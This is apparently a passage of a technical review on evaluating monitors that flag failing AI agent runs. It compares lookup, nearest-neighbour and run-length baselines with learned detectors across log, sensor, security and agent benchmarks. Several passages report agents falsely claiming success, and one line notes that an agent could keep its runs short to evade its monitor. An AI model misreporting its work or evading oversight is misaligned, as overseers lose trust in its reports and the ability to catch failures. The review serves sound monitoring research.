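Suppose the test data contains 1,000 normal rows, of which 900 are copies of training rows, and 50 abnormal rows, all of them new.

| | Copy of a training row | New |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 100 |
| Abnormal | 0 | 50 |

Lookup gives a score of 0 to the copies and 1 to the new rows. A randomly chosen abnormal row therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one 90% of the time and ties with it 10% of the time. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Without the 900 copies, every remaining row scores 1, every comparison is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.50. The abnormal rows and the rule have not changed, so the higher AUROC came entirely from recognising copies.

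If a share *c* of the normal rows and a share *a* of the abnormal rows have copies in the training data, lookup's AUROC is 0.5 + (*c* − *a*)/2, so it depends only on the difference between the two shares.

Copies also make differences between monitors look smaller. A learned monitor that ranks all 900 copies below every abnormal row and achieves an AUROC of 0.70 on the new rows would have an overall AUROC of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97. Lookup achieves 0.50 on the new rows and 0.95 overall, so the learned monitor's advantage is 0.20 on new rows but only 0.02 overall.

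If an abnormal record is identical to a normal one in every recorded column, no detector can tell them apart from those columns. A detector that flags the abnormal record must also flag the normal one.

### Repetition in software logs

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in software logs, which, like agent records, are time-ordered sequences of a limited set of events. The best-known benchmark, HDFS, comes from a distributed file system running on more than 200 rented Amazon machines. Each of its 575,061 sequences collects the messages about one block of stored data. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, report that 16,838 of the blocks, or 2.93%, are abnormal. Only 26,814 of the sequences are distinct, so 95% repeat an earlier one.

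A repeated sequence can still be abnormal. In the Hadoop set, which comes from data-processing jobs, about three quarters of the abnormal sequences are identical to normal ones. A detector that receives only the sequence of events, and never flags a sequence that also occurs in normal operation, can therefore catch at most about a quarter of these anomalies. This limit applies to the chosen representation. Timestamps, parameter values or a different way of grouping the messages might separate some of the cases.

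Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) concluded in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* that most anomalies in these benchmarks do not appear as changes in the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough to reach high detection rates. Their repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, has scripts that group the logs into sequences and apply basic detectors. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a neural network has learned anything about the order of events.

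In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) cite the same review for the finding that even sequence length detects anomalies well on HDFS. They tested four fast detectors on seven datasets, with three ways of representing the text and eight ways of preparing the data. One detector, a form of lookup, counts the terms in a log line or sequence that never occurred in training. A term is a word, a three-character fragment or an event type.

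| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Count of unseen terms | 0.662 |
| KMeans (distance to the nearest cluster centre) | 0.649 |
| Average rarity of the terms | 0.598 |
| Isolation forest (how easily random splits isolate a record) | 0.573 |

Lookup ranks first even though half of the setups leave anomalies in the training data. This severely weakens lookup, because it treats any abnormal term in the reference set as known. Nyyssölä and colleagues report a group of results at exactly 0.5 for this reason. If lookup scored 0.5 in every setup with unfiltered training data, its average with clean data would be about 0.82.

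The average also combines very different results from individual datasets. With clean training data, lookup was nearly perfect on Liberty, a set of supercomputer logs in which failures produce new kinds of message. It did badly on HDFS, even though many sequences there are repeated, probably because it looks up single terms and an abnormal sequence can consist of familiar events. It also did badly on LO2Token, a set of logs from the login service of a microservice system. Nyyssölä and colleagues checked the data and found that the lines typical of failures also appear in normal runs, only less often. Lookup therefore doesn't flag them, just as it didn't flag the repeated refund in our example. KMeans was generally the best detector on that dataset.

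### Shuffled and chronological splits

Developers can choose training data at random or take the earliest part of the log. Random selection can put records from after the test period into the training set. Le and Zhang found that this can leak information and produce unreasonably high accuracy, especially for models trained mainly on normal logs. Nyyssölä and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern: random selection changed the mean AUROC of their four unsupervised detectors only from 0.625 to 0.617, but for a decision tree trained on labelled anomalies, it raised AUROC from 0.867 to 0.950 and F1 from 0.789 to 0.963.

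Nyyssölä and colleagues suspect that their results differ from earlier work because their training sets were small, with 5% of the data in all but one case. The difference may also arise because a supervised model can memorise anomalies. If a fault produces the same message a thousand times, shuffling puts correctly labelled copies in both the training and test data. A detector trained only on normal records can't benefit from repeated anomalies, although it can still benefit from repeated normal records.

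A chronological split keeps later records out of the training data but does not remove duplicates. In the datasets that Nyyssölä and colleagues group into sequences, most event types appear early in the log, so later records consist largely of known events. They also report that DeepLog, a neural network that predicts the next log event, needed less than 1% of HDFS for training. Each distinct sequence in HDFS occurs 21 times on average, which makes this result easier to understand.

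*A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (Ali, Boufaied and colleagues, 2023) also found that supervised traditional and deep learning methods had similar accuracy on most of its seven datasets. Methods trained only on normal logs, known as one-class training, were significantly worse, whether traditional or deep. This matters for agent monitors because many of them use one-class training.

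Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Try with Simpler*, identified unseen events as a major weakness of the traditional methods. A harmless software update can introduce a message that no training log contains, and an exact match then fails. They therefore represented each event by the meanings of its words, so that a new message is placed near old ones with similar wording. They combined this with principal component analysis (PCA), a decades-old method that finds the main directions of variation in data. The combination averaged an F1 of 0.959 over five datasets, compared with 0.983 for the best deep method, and took less than a five-thousandth of the time to fit. The nearest-neighbour score likewise differs from lookup by using similarity instead of exact matches.

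### Nearest neighbours on sensor data

Sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so lookup is of little use for them, but distance still works. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared simple baselines with published neural networks on data from water plants and computer servers. They rescaled each sensor's readings to its training range and scored each moment by its distance to the nearest training moment, ignoring the order of the readings.

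The comparison also included two other simple scores. One is the magnitude of the vector of readings, which needs no reference set. The other uses PCA to find the main directions in which the sensors vary together, rebuilds each reading from those directions alone, and takes the reconstruction error as the score. The best published network in the comparison was GDN. It learns which sensors are related and uses this to forecast each sensor from the others.

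| F1 on each moment | Magnitude | Nearest neighbour | PCA error | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment, 51 sensors) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| WADI (water distribution, 127 sensors) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.501 | 0.347 |
| WADI, subset of 112 sensors | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.571 |
| SMD (28 servers, 38 measurements each) | 0.404 | 0.463 | 0.572 | 0.526 |

The nearest-neighbour score is close to GDN on two of the four rows and clearly behind on the other two. PCA beats both on all four, probably because it captures how the sensors move together, so a reading can be far from every stored example and still get a low score if it fits those relationships. On SWaT and the full WADI data, the nearest-neighbour score does no better than the magnitude, so the stored readings add nothing beyond the fact that anomalies involve larger values.

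Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a linear model to imitate the output of GDN. On SWaT, the linear model reached an F1 of 0.808, compared with 0.810 for GDN. On the smaller WADI set, it reached 0.543, compared with 0.571. A linear function can therefore reproduce nearly all of GDN's detection performance on these benchmarks.

All of these F1 values use the threshold that worked best on the test labels, which inflates every method's score. Sarfraz and colleagues also say researchers should stop using SWaT because it is flawed. Readers can use the table to compare methods on the same data, but an operator can't use it to predict performance.

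Sarfraz and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour method on four single-sensor blood pressure series with artificial anomalies, using windows of five values instead of single readings. With a window, the distance can reflect the shape of the signal. The method's F1 ranged from 0.786 to 0.973, about the same as that of a specialised method for finding unusual subsequences.

Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, keep the nearest-neighbour score but learn the space in which to measure distance. Their method works in four steps:

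1. It cuts the normal training series into short overlapping windows and rescales each window to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It trains a small neural network to turn each window into 64 numbers. Training pulls slightly shifted versions of a window together and pushes dissimilar windows apart. Early in training, the network also practises telling whether two windows are consecutive.
3. It stores a representative tenth of the training windows in this new form.
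4. It scores a new window by its average distance to the three nearest stored windows, and each moment by the average over all windows that contain it.

On TSB-AD, which Berghaus also used, PaAno had a VUS-PR of 0.53 on series with one variable. A version of PCA applied to windows came second with 0.42. PaAno's lead was smaller on series with several variables, where it scored 0.43 and a recent neural network scored 0.40.

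Park and Kang also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without either training objective, which presumably leaves the network with its random starting weights, the method still scored 0.48 on single series, higher than any competing method in their comparison. Most of the lead there therefore comes from rescaled windows and stored examples, and training adds the last five points. Training matters more on series with several sensors, where the untrained version scored 0.36, below the best competitor.

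The rescaling removes the level of the signal, which could matter for agents because a long stretch of uniformly slow tool calls might look like a stretch of fast ones. On TSB-AD, rescaling helped on balance, and the single-series score fell to 0.45 without it.

### Flagging programs that have never run before

The most direct comparison between lookup and a learned monitor comes from computer security. In *GRASP*, Buchta, Kleiner and colleagues (2026) look for intruders in audit records, which list the files, network connections and other processes that each process on a machine has used. Their neural network predicts which program a process is running from this activity, with the program's name hidden. A wrong prediction raises an alarm, unless the network made the same mistake on the training data.

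Buchta and colleagues noticed that GRASP still found nearly all attacks in two datasets when they removed the surrounding activity, so they tried a baseline that flags every process whose program is absent from the training data. The table combines their results for both methods on nine datasets of simulated attacks. GRASP's figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Attacks found, lookup | Alarms, lookup | Attacks found, GRASP | Alarms, GRASP |
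|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets E3 | 100% | 71 | 100% | 447 |
| Theia E3 | 100% | 150 | 100% | 372 |
| Clearscope E3 | 0% | 1,557 | 0% | 1,577 |
| OpTC 051 | 100% | 106 | 100% | 115 |
| OpTC 201 | 100% | 273 | 100% | 428 |
| OpTC 501 | 100% | 86 | 100% | 204 |
| Cadets E5 | 100% | 72 | 100% | 165 |
| Theia E5 | 0% | 2 | 0% | 161 |
| Clearscope E5 | 50% | 33 | 100% | 109 |

Lookup finds every attack on six datasets, and GRASP on seven. Leaving out Clearscope E3, where neither finds anything, lookup raises 793 alarms in total and GRASP about 2,000. The lookup figure for Clearscope E3 is also doubtful, because Buchta and colleagues elsewhere count only 16 processes with new programs there. GRASP in effect includes lookup, so it can hardly raise fewer alarms. Its network can only guess programs from the training data, so a process running a new program always counts as a wrong guess.

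Buchta and colleagues also reran two earlier learned systems, ORTHRUS and VELOX, on the first six datasets with default settings. Lookup found all attacks in five of the datasets, ORTHRUS in four and VELOX in one. Both learned systems raised far fewer alarms than lookup in most cases. Their developers had reported better results with settings tuned to each dataset.

Lookup detected these attacks easily because the attackers brought their own programs. A careful intruder may use only programs already on the machine. To approximate this, Buchta and colleagues deleted all processes with unseen programs and ran GRASP again. Lookup would raise no alarms on such data. GRASP still found all attacks in two datasets, some in three, and none in the other four. This is the clearest evidence that the network learned something beyond a list of known programs. The test is rough, though, because the deletion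 removed whole steps of the attacks without replacing them.

An equivalent for agents would flag any tool, or any pair of consecutive tools, that never occurred in healthy runs. If a learned monitor mostly catches runs with a new tool, an allow-list could replace it. To improve on the allow-list, the learned monitor has to catch misuse of familiar tools, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

### Whether to remove the copies

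A good argument against removing duplicates before a test is that real traffic repeats, so a monitor in use will receive the copies too. In the worked example, lookup flags 150 of 1,050 rows and catches all 50 abnormal ones, which would save an operator most of the reading. Once the copies are removed, the same rule flags every row and looks worthless. If nine in ten normal rows in real traffic are repeats, the first result better predicts what the operator will experience.

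Others have criticised the attack datasets because the normal activity is so repetitive. Buchta and colleagues reply, about their own data, that servers and industrial systems do behave this way, though they expect detectors trained on it to transfer less well to ordinary users' computers, where activity is more varied. The same distinction probably applies to agents, since one that checks delivery dates all day behaves more like a server than one that does open-ended research.

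But not all copies reflect real traffic. A benchmark that runs each task five times creates repetition that an operator may never see, and double logging records one event twice. Real repetition can also stop when the logs change. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version. If a new tool or prompt cut the share of copies in our example from 90% to 50%, lookup's AUROC would fall from 0.95 to 0.75 and its false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 50%.

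Reporting both results avoids this problem. The first uses all test records at their natural frequency, after correcting logging errors, and estimates performance while the traffic stays the same. The second uses only test records without a copy in the training data and shows how the monitor handles new behaviour. Readers also need the share of test records that are copies and the score of lookup alone. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) provides a useful example with three public log datasets. For training shares from 20% to 80%, it lists how many distinct normal and abnormal lines the data contains, and how many of those in the test part are absent from training.

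Removing exact copies is not enough for agents, because near-copies remain. A refund for a lamp and a refund for a kettle differ in order number, wording and latency, but a nearest-neighbour method will score them as almost identical. Developers can hold out whole tasks or templates, so that no attempt at a test task appears in training. This measures performance on unfamiliar tasks, whereas splitting by run measures it on familiar ones. Reporting results for each task also helps, because one task with hundreds of near-identical runs can otherwise dominate the average.

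None of the duplicate counts above comes from agent runs, and the share of copies in an agent dataset will depend heavily on how the runs are represented. With as few distinct symbols as Cho and colleagues used, short runs of the same task may well produce identical sequences, while full transcripts will rarely match word for word. Counting exact copies is therefore more important for developers who compare monitors on symbol sequences, but those who use the full text still have to look for near-copies.

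Operators can keep a reference set current by adding recent runs. Park and Kang suggest doing this for PaAno by replacing the oldest windows with new normal ones, without retraining. But a failed run may be added unnoticed. With exact lookup, one such run is enough to make every later copy of the failure look normal, while with an average over three neighbours it takes three such runs.

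## Run length and token count as failure detectors

A detector based on run length is even simpler than lookup and nearest-neighbour monitors because it doesn't need a store of past runs. It ranks runs by how many steps the agent took, or how many tokens it wrote, and treats the longest as the most likely failures. On agent benchmarks, learned monitors often have trouble beating this zero-parameter rule.

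### Why failed runs are often longer

In the dataset behind *ReCast* (2026), which holds 2,540 runs by three language models, failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that failed runs were also longer, by 12.6% to 82.5%, for three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an agent answering hard search questions succeeded in 279 of the 287 runs that ended within 20 actions, but in only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100.

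Failed runs tend to be longer partly because an agent usually stops once it has an answer or a working repair, and an agent that has gone wrong may not get there for a long time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the point at which each of 47 failed coding runs went wrong. The median was 28% of the way through, so most of a typical failed run came after that point. Task difficulty also contributes, because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often.

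The length of a failed run also depends on when the software around the agent stops it. *MobileGym* (2026) compared a phone agent in a simulator and on real phones. On tasks that the untrained agent failed in both settings, its runs averaged 16.7 steps in the simulator, which stops loops early, and 38.3 on the phones, where nothing stopped them before the step limit.

The link between long runs and failure disappears or reverses when agents fail by stopping early. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents use a simulator to answer chemistry questions in at most 24 steps. Over 60% of the strongest agents' failures reached that limit. Fewer than 10% did for a group of mid-tier agents, which tended to commit to a wrong answer after 7 to 9 steps, about the length of a typical run. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four task sources, but not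 in a test of function calling.

### Six detectors on 660 customer-service runs

Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a collection of τ-bench runs, to study failures that raise no error. Its main test set has 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with another language model playing the customer. The final state of the shop's or airline's database determines whether a run succeeded. Only 64 runs did, and these serve as the trusted runs, the examples of normal behaviour for every detector that needs a reference. Naagarajan and Streif exclude each successful run from the reference when scoring it, to avoid overstating the detectors' performance.

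The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, for all runs and for each domain where they report it.

| Detector | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detector | 0.670 | | |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

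The activation detector applies the distance-from-mean score from the first section to the activations inside the agent's network. It ranks first, but a plain count of steps comes second, ahead of three methods that examine what the agent did or wrote.

The cycle detector looks for repeated tool calls and repetitive text. Its tool-call check found any repetition in only 27.2% of failed runs, and in 14.1% of successful ones. Most failures here are omissions, and an agent can give up without looping.

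The text embedding turns the agent's messages into a vector and measures its distance from the average successful run. Its score depends heavily on which model plays the customer. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, the embedding scored 0.805. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with a local open model and kept the agent's settings the same, the embedding's score fell to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

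The judge is the Mistral model that labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Its score here is the probability it assigns to failure. It did no better than chance, probably because the transcript doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as one that omitted a required change. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges and five prompts on τ²-bench to detect runs in which the agent wrongly claims success. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, whereas a word-frequency classifier trained with labelled failures reached 0.83 on unseen tasks.

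### What pooling hides

Transcript length scores 0.640 over all runs, which suggests a modest but useful signal. The score is 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents work longer before giving up, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs are slightly shorter than successful ones. Reviewing the longest retail runs first would therefore be slightly worse for finding failures than picking runs at random.

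The pooled AUROC also includes comparisons between airline and retail runs, which no operator would make. It is computed from 38,144 pairs, each matching one of the 596 failures with one of the 64 successes. Retail accounts for 442 of the failures but only 18 of the successes, and the other 46 successes are airline runs. As a result, 53% of the pairs match a failed retail run with a successful airline run. Any general difference in length between the two jobs therefore raises or lowers the score, whether or not length predicts failure within either job.

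We can remove these mixed pairs by averaging the two domain scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each. The score for transcript length then drops from 0.640 to 0.59, and the score for step count drops from 0.716 to 0.67. The activation detector stays at 0.79. Pooling the domains made the two length baselines look better than they are within a single domain, and on another dataset it could instead make them look worse.

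### Removing the effect of length

If failed runs are longer, a learned monitor may perform well only because its score rises with length. To check this, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a straight line that predicts each detector's score from the logarithm of transcript length, subtracted the prediction, and computed AUROC on the remainder. The activation detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, and the text embedding's from 0.551 to 0.543. The activations therefore carry information that transcript length does not, though more than a third of their margin over chance disappeared.

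Part of that loss may arise because the detector scores a run by its most unusual step, and a longer run has more chances to include a very unusual one. If every step independently had a 2% chance of exceeding a given score, 10% of 5-step runs would contain such a step, compared with 33% of 20-step runs. Averaging over steps avoids this effect. On a set of 150 similar runs, the average gave an AUROC of 0.651 and the maximum 0.810. Length may explain only part of that gap, because averaging also dilutes abnormal steps.

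The adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose an agent gets confused, which makes its activations unusual and its run long. The regression then subtracts some of the unusual activations as an effect of length, although they were a real symptom of failure. The adjusted score of 0.679 is therefore probably a cautious estimate of what the activations reveal about failure beyond what transcript length already does.

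Naagarajan and Streif specified three tests in advance. Two compared the activations with transcript length and with the text embedding, and both differences were clear (p < 0.001). The third tested whether the activations and the text embedding were equivalent. Step count is the stronger baseline in every column of the table, but the paper reports no test against it and no adjustment for it, so the results don't show how much the activations add to step count. This omission is odd because the paper judges other methods by their gain over the best simple rule.

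Across all runs, the activation detector beats transcript length by 0.147 but step count by only 0.071. On airline tasks, its lead over step count is only 0.014. Nearly all the evidence that activations improve on counting steps therefore comes from retail tasks, where the activation detector scores 0.794 and step count scores 0.585. The retail comparison includes only 18 successful runs, which may cover fewer than 18 tasks because the agent attempted tasks repeatedly. In an earlier set of retail runs with only 5 successes, the activation detector scored 0.473. Five successes are too few to build or test a detector, but the difference between 0.473 and 0.794 shows how uncertain the retail figure is.

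Results on simpler tasks are also mixed. Naagarajan and Streif ran the same detector on agents with a calculator that solved school mathematics problems and answered questions about financial tables, counting a wrong answer as a failure. Across seven combinations of task and model, the activations detected failures better than transcript length in four, equally well in one and less well in two. The activations did worst relative to length with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where they scored 0.65 and length scored 0.76.

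### An alarm for desktop agents

SILENT-Bench scores runs after they end. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor both during and after runs. The monitored agent uses the Qwen3.7-plus model and operates an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, and fully solved 290. In 64 of the 71 failures, the agent ended by claiming success. The median successful run took 10 steps, and the median failed run took 23.

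CURA, the monitor, uses only what the surrounding software can record. Its signals fall into four groups:

- **Effort:** the number of steps and the number of tokens the agent wrote.
- **Wording:** phrases such as "going in circles" or "different approach", and cases where the agent announces a change of plan but repeats a recent action.
- **Execution:** how far a step's duration, token count, reasoning length and effect on the screen depart from those of successful steps of the same type.
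- **Vision:** how far the next screenshot differs from the prediction of a linear model trained on successful runs.

To score finished runs, Kumar and colleagues combined eight such signals in a logistic regression, which learns its weights from labelled successes and failures. They tested it only on tasks it had not been trained on. The combination had an AUROC of 0.828. Total token count, which needs no fitting, had an AUROC of 0.802, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). In a stricter test, Kumar and colleagues chose the signals and fitted every component again within each training split, and the combination's AUROC was also 0.802.

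Step count alone scored only 0.702, so token count was a much better measure of length here. On SILENT-Bench, however, step count beat transcript length. Developers can't know in advance which count will work better, so they should test both.

For a weaker agent, a 7-billion-parameter open model on the same tasks, the learned combination did worse than token count alone. Token count scored 0.818, a regression on the two effort signals scored 0.784, and the combination that added the execution and vision signals scored 0.768. This agent solved only 113 tasks, which left fewer examples of normal behaviour to learn from.

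Unlike the score for finished runs, the live alarm standardises six signals at each step, adds them up, and feeds the total into a CUSUM. Two new signals measure how often the agent returns to screens it has already visited and how varied those visits are. The alarm needs no labelled failures, because the developers fixed the direction of every signal in advance and used successful runs to set everything else.

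Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. It starts with a threshold so high that hardly any successful run reaches it, then lowers the threshold in stages. At each stage, a binomial test checks whether the calibration runs rule out a false-alarm rate above the budget. The method stops at the first threshold that fails the test and uses the one before it. For example, with 290 calibration runs and a 10% budget, a true rate of 10% would give 29 false alarms on average. It would give 20 or fewer less than 5% of the time, so the chosen threshold can produce at most 20 false alarms on the calibration runs, or about 7%. The method keeps the true rate within budget with 95% confidence, as long as future successful runs resemble the calibration runs. It does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

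Two simple alarms were calibrated in the same way. One applies CUSUM to the token counts alone, and the other goes off when a run reaches a fixed number of steps. The table shows the share of the 71 failures that each alarm caught.

| False-alarm budget | CURA, new runs | CURA, calibration runs | Token CUSUM | Step count | Step threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 74 |
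| 10% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 40 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 26 |

The first column averages 200 random splits in which the successful test runs were held out from fitting and calibration. The two simple alarms have no such held-out test, so their figures compare most directly with the second column. Kumar and colleagues use the first column in their headline comparison, which puts CURA at a slight disadvantage.

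At the 10% budget, CURA caught 0.41 of failures and both simple alarms caught 0.34, a difference of about five failures. At 20%, CURA caught 0.56. The abstract compares this with the token alarm's 0.38, but the step-count alarm reached 0.47, which halves CURA's lead. Kumar and colleagues report no significance test for these live comparisons, and with 71 failures, a gap of five could easily be due to chance. The results favour CURA at the two larger budgets but don't establish the size of its advantage.

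CURA also depends on long runs. At the 10% budget, it caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks involving several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the media player and word processor. The missed runs tended to end quickly with a confident, wrong claim of success, and a step counter misses that kind of run too.

### Final length and running count

CURA barely beat token count on finished runs but seems to beat simple counters during runs. These results are compatible because a run's final length is unknown until it ends, so a live alarm cannot use it. A fair baseline for a live monitor is a running count, with its own threshold set on successful runs and the same limit on false alarms as the monitor.

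A running step count never goes down, so it reaches a threshold of 40 if and only if the run's final length is at least 40. An alarm based on the running count therefore catches the same failures and raises the same false alarms as one that applies the same cutoff to final length. The only difference is that it goes off at step 40 instead of at the end of the run.

A detector that scores well on finished runs can still be useless if its alarm comes too late. The weak 7B agent reached its 100-step limit in 147 runs, of which only 15 succeeded. A rule that flags every run at the limit would catch 132 of the agent's 248 failures and flag 13% of its successes, but it would save no steps because the run is already over. CURA's alarms at the 10% budget came a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. Kumar and colleagues don't give this figure for the simple alarms.

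AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept, while a false-alarm budget sets a single threshold. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore catch very different shares of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate.

The live comparison omits an obvious baseline, an alarm that goes off when a run's total tokens pass a fixed number. Total tokens was the best single signal on finished runs. Kumar and colleagues instead tested a CUSUM of tokens, which subtracts an ordinary amount at each step, so a long run of ordinary steps raises the total but hardly moves the CUSUM. The comparison therefore leaves open whether CURA would beat the simplest token alarm.

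In a second live comparison, on coding agents, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. An alarm stops the run. They calibrated a step-count rule in the same way as the learned monitors and gave it the same budgets. At a target of 5% of successful runs wrongly stopped, their monitor saved 20.4% of the agent's tokens and the step-count rule saved 11.4%. A version of AgentStop, an earlier monitor that uses token probabilities, token counts and repeated steps, saved 12.5%.

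The 9-point gain over step count is good evidence that the text of a run contains early signs of failure. But this monitor learned from thousands of labelled runs, including failures, so the result doesn't apply to one-class monitors. The monitor also uses the step number as an input.

Many evaluations don't include a simple count of steps or tokens as a baseline. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) predict failure after each step of a web agent's run from 31 features of its behaviour, including the step number. They compare their monitor with several measures of the agent's confidence, but not with the step number alone. That baseline could be strong, because in a failed run they label every step before the first uncorrected critical error as healthy and every later step as failing. Late steps are therefore more likely to be labelled failing,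 and a monitor could use the step number to improve its predictions without recognising any error.

### Whether to correct for length

In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using run length alone to detect failures, concluding that length reflects both task difficulty and agent ability. They studied 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when they compared runs within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

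The reversal shows that extra steps are not harmful in themselves, but it is weaker evidence against a length alarm. Within a task, the successful and failed runs come from different agents, so the comparison may mostly reflect stronger agents working more thoroughly. An operator usually runs one agent on many tasks, as in the first comparison, where failed runs tended to be longer for all 19 agents. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task would give the most informative comparison, but neither analysis includes them.

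Task difficulty is also a good reason for an operator to check a run. In CURA, a separate stage checks whether the task is possible before the desktop agent starts work. The number of tokens written in that check predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.690, about the same as the 0.688 achieved by combining all the signals available at that point. The main run had not begun, so this signal can't come from the agent getting stuck in it. It probably reflects the difficulty of the task.

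However, run length is a poor guide to failure once conditions change. A new step limit, a loop breaker or a different mix of tasks can shift run lengths even when the agent is equally reliable. A learned threshold has the same problem. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. They also point out that an agent with a reason to avoid detection could keep its runs short, and they advise developers never to train an agent against its own monitor.

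An evaluation needs to correct for run length if it claims that a monitor recognises faulty behaviour, because a monitor that merely tracks length would otherwise pass. To show only that a monitor finds failing runs, it is enough to compare it with a counter under the same budget. If the counter does as well, the operator should use the counter. Wang and colleagues build part of the length correction into training. They pair failed and successful runs of the same task at a similar stage and train their monitor to tell them apart, so neither difficulty nor length helps much with those pairs.

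Evaluators can also control for step count without regression, by comparing runs at the same step. They take all runs still active at step 20, score each on its first 20 steps, and compute AUROC for whether it eventually fails. Every run in this group has the same step count, so a step counter scores exactly 0.5, and a monitor that scores higher is using other information. Repeating the test at steps 10, 20 and 40 shows how early that information appears. Running it separately for each type of task avoids comparing runs from different types, which distorts pooled scores. Token totals still differ between runs at the same step, so the running token total is still a necessary baseline.

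## Naming the failing step from its position alone

Some monitors must identify which step of a failed run went wrong, so that a developer knows where to look. This task is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the definition that much later work uses. A step is a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several such steps, the earliest gets the label. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

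A positional rule picks a step without using the run's content. "Always first" picks step 1, "always last" the final step, and "always middle" the one halfway between. In the refund run, these are steps 1, 8 and 5. A person might blame step 4, where the first refund attempt timed out, or step 8, where the agent gave up. A rule's score therefore depends on how the people who built the benchmark decide such cases.

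### Measuring the gain over position

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the run lengths, the labelled steps and each method's answers:

1. Score the three rules, along with a random guess, which is right with probability 1/*n* on a run of *n* steps.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Use one half to find which of the three rules does best, and measure that rule's accuracy on the other. Repeat this with many random splits and average the results.
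3. Subtract that average from the method's accuracy. The difference is the positional lift. Report it with a bootstrap interval and a test of whether chance could explain it.
4. When testing many methods or datasets, adjust for the number of tests, and credit only the methods whose lift remains positive.

The second step chooses the rule on one half of the runs and scores it on the other, because the best of three scores on a small dataset is partly luck. Using the same runs for both inflated the baseline by 1.1 points on average and 4.6 at most in the paper's main comparison.

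Positional lift is a plain difference, whereas the skill formula from the first section also divides by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This makes skill unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. On one dataset, always-last is right on 106 of 110 runs and a learned method is right on 13, so the skill would be −23.

### Where the last step wins

Naagarajan and Streif tested several ways of naming the failing step on their τ-bench runs. One picks the step where the agent's internal activations are furthest from normal, another picks the first tool error, and a third uses GPT-4o to read the run. The table shows their main learned result for each group of runs. The results in the first three rows come from the activations, and those in the last two come from a language-model judge.

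| Agent and domain | Failures | Random guess | Always last | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 110 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B, airline | 27 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | 47 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

In the three Llama groups, always-last beat every other method tested. The judge did better than always-last on the Qwen runs, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The small gain on the Gemma runs could easily be due to chance.

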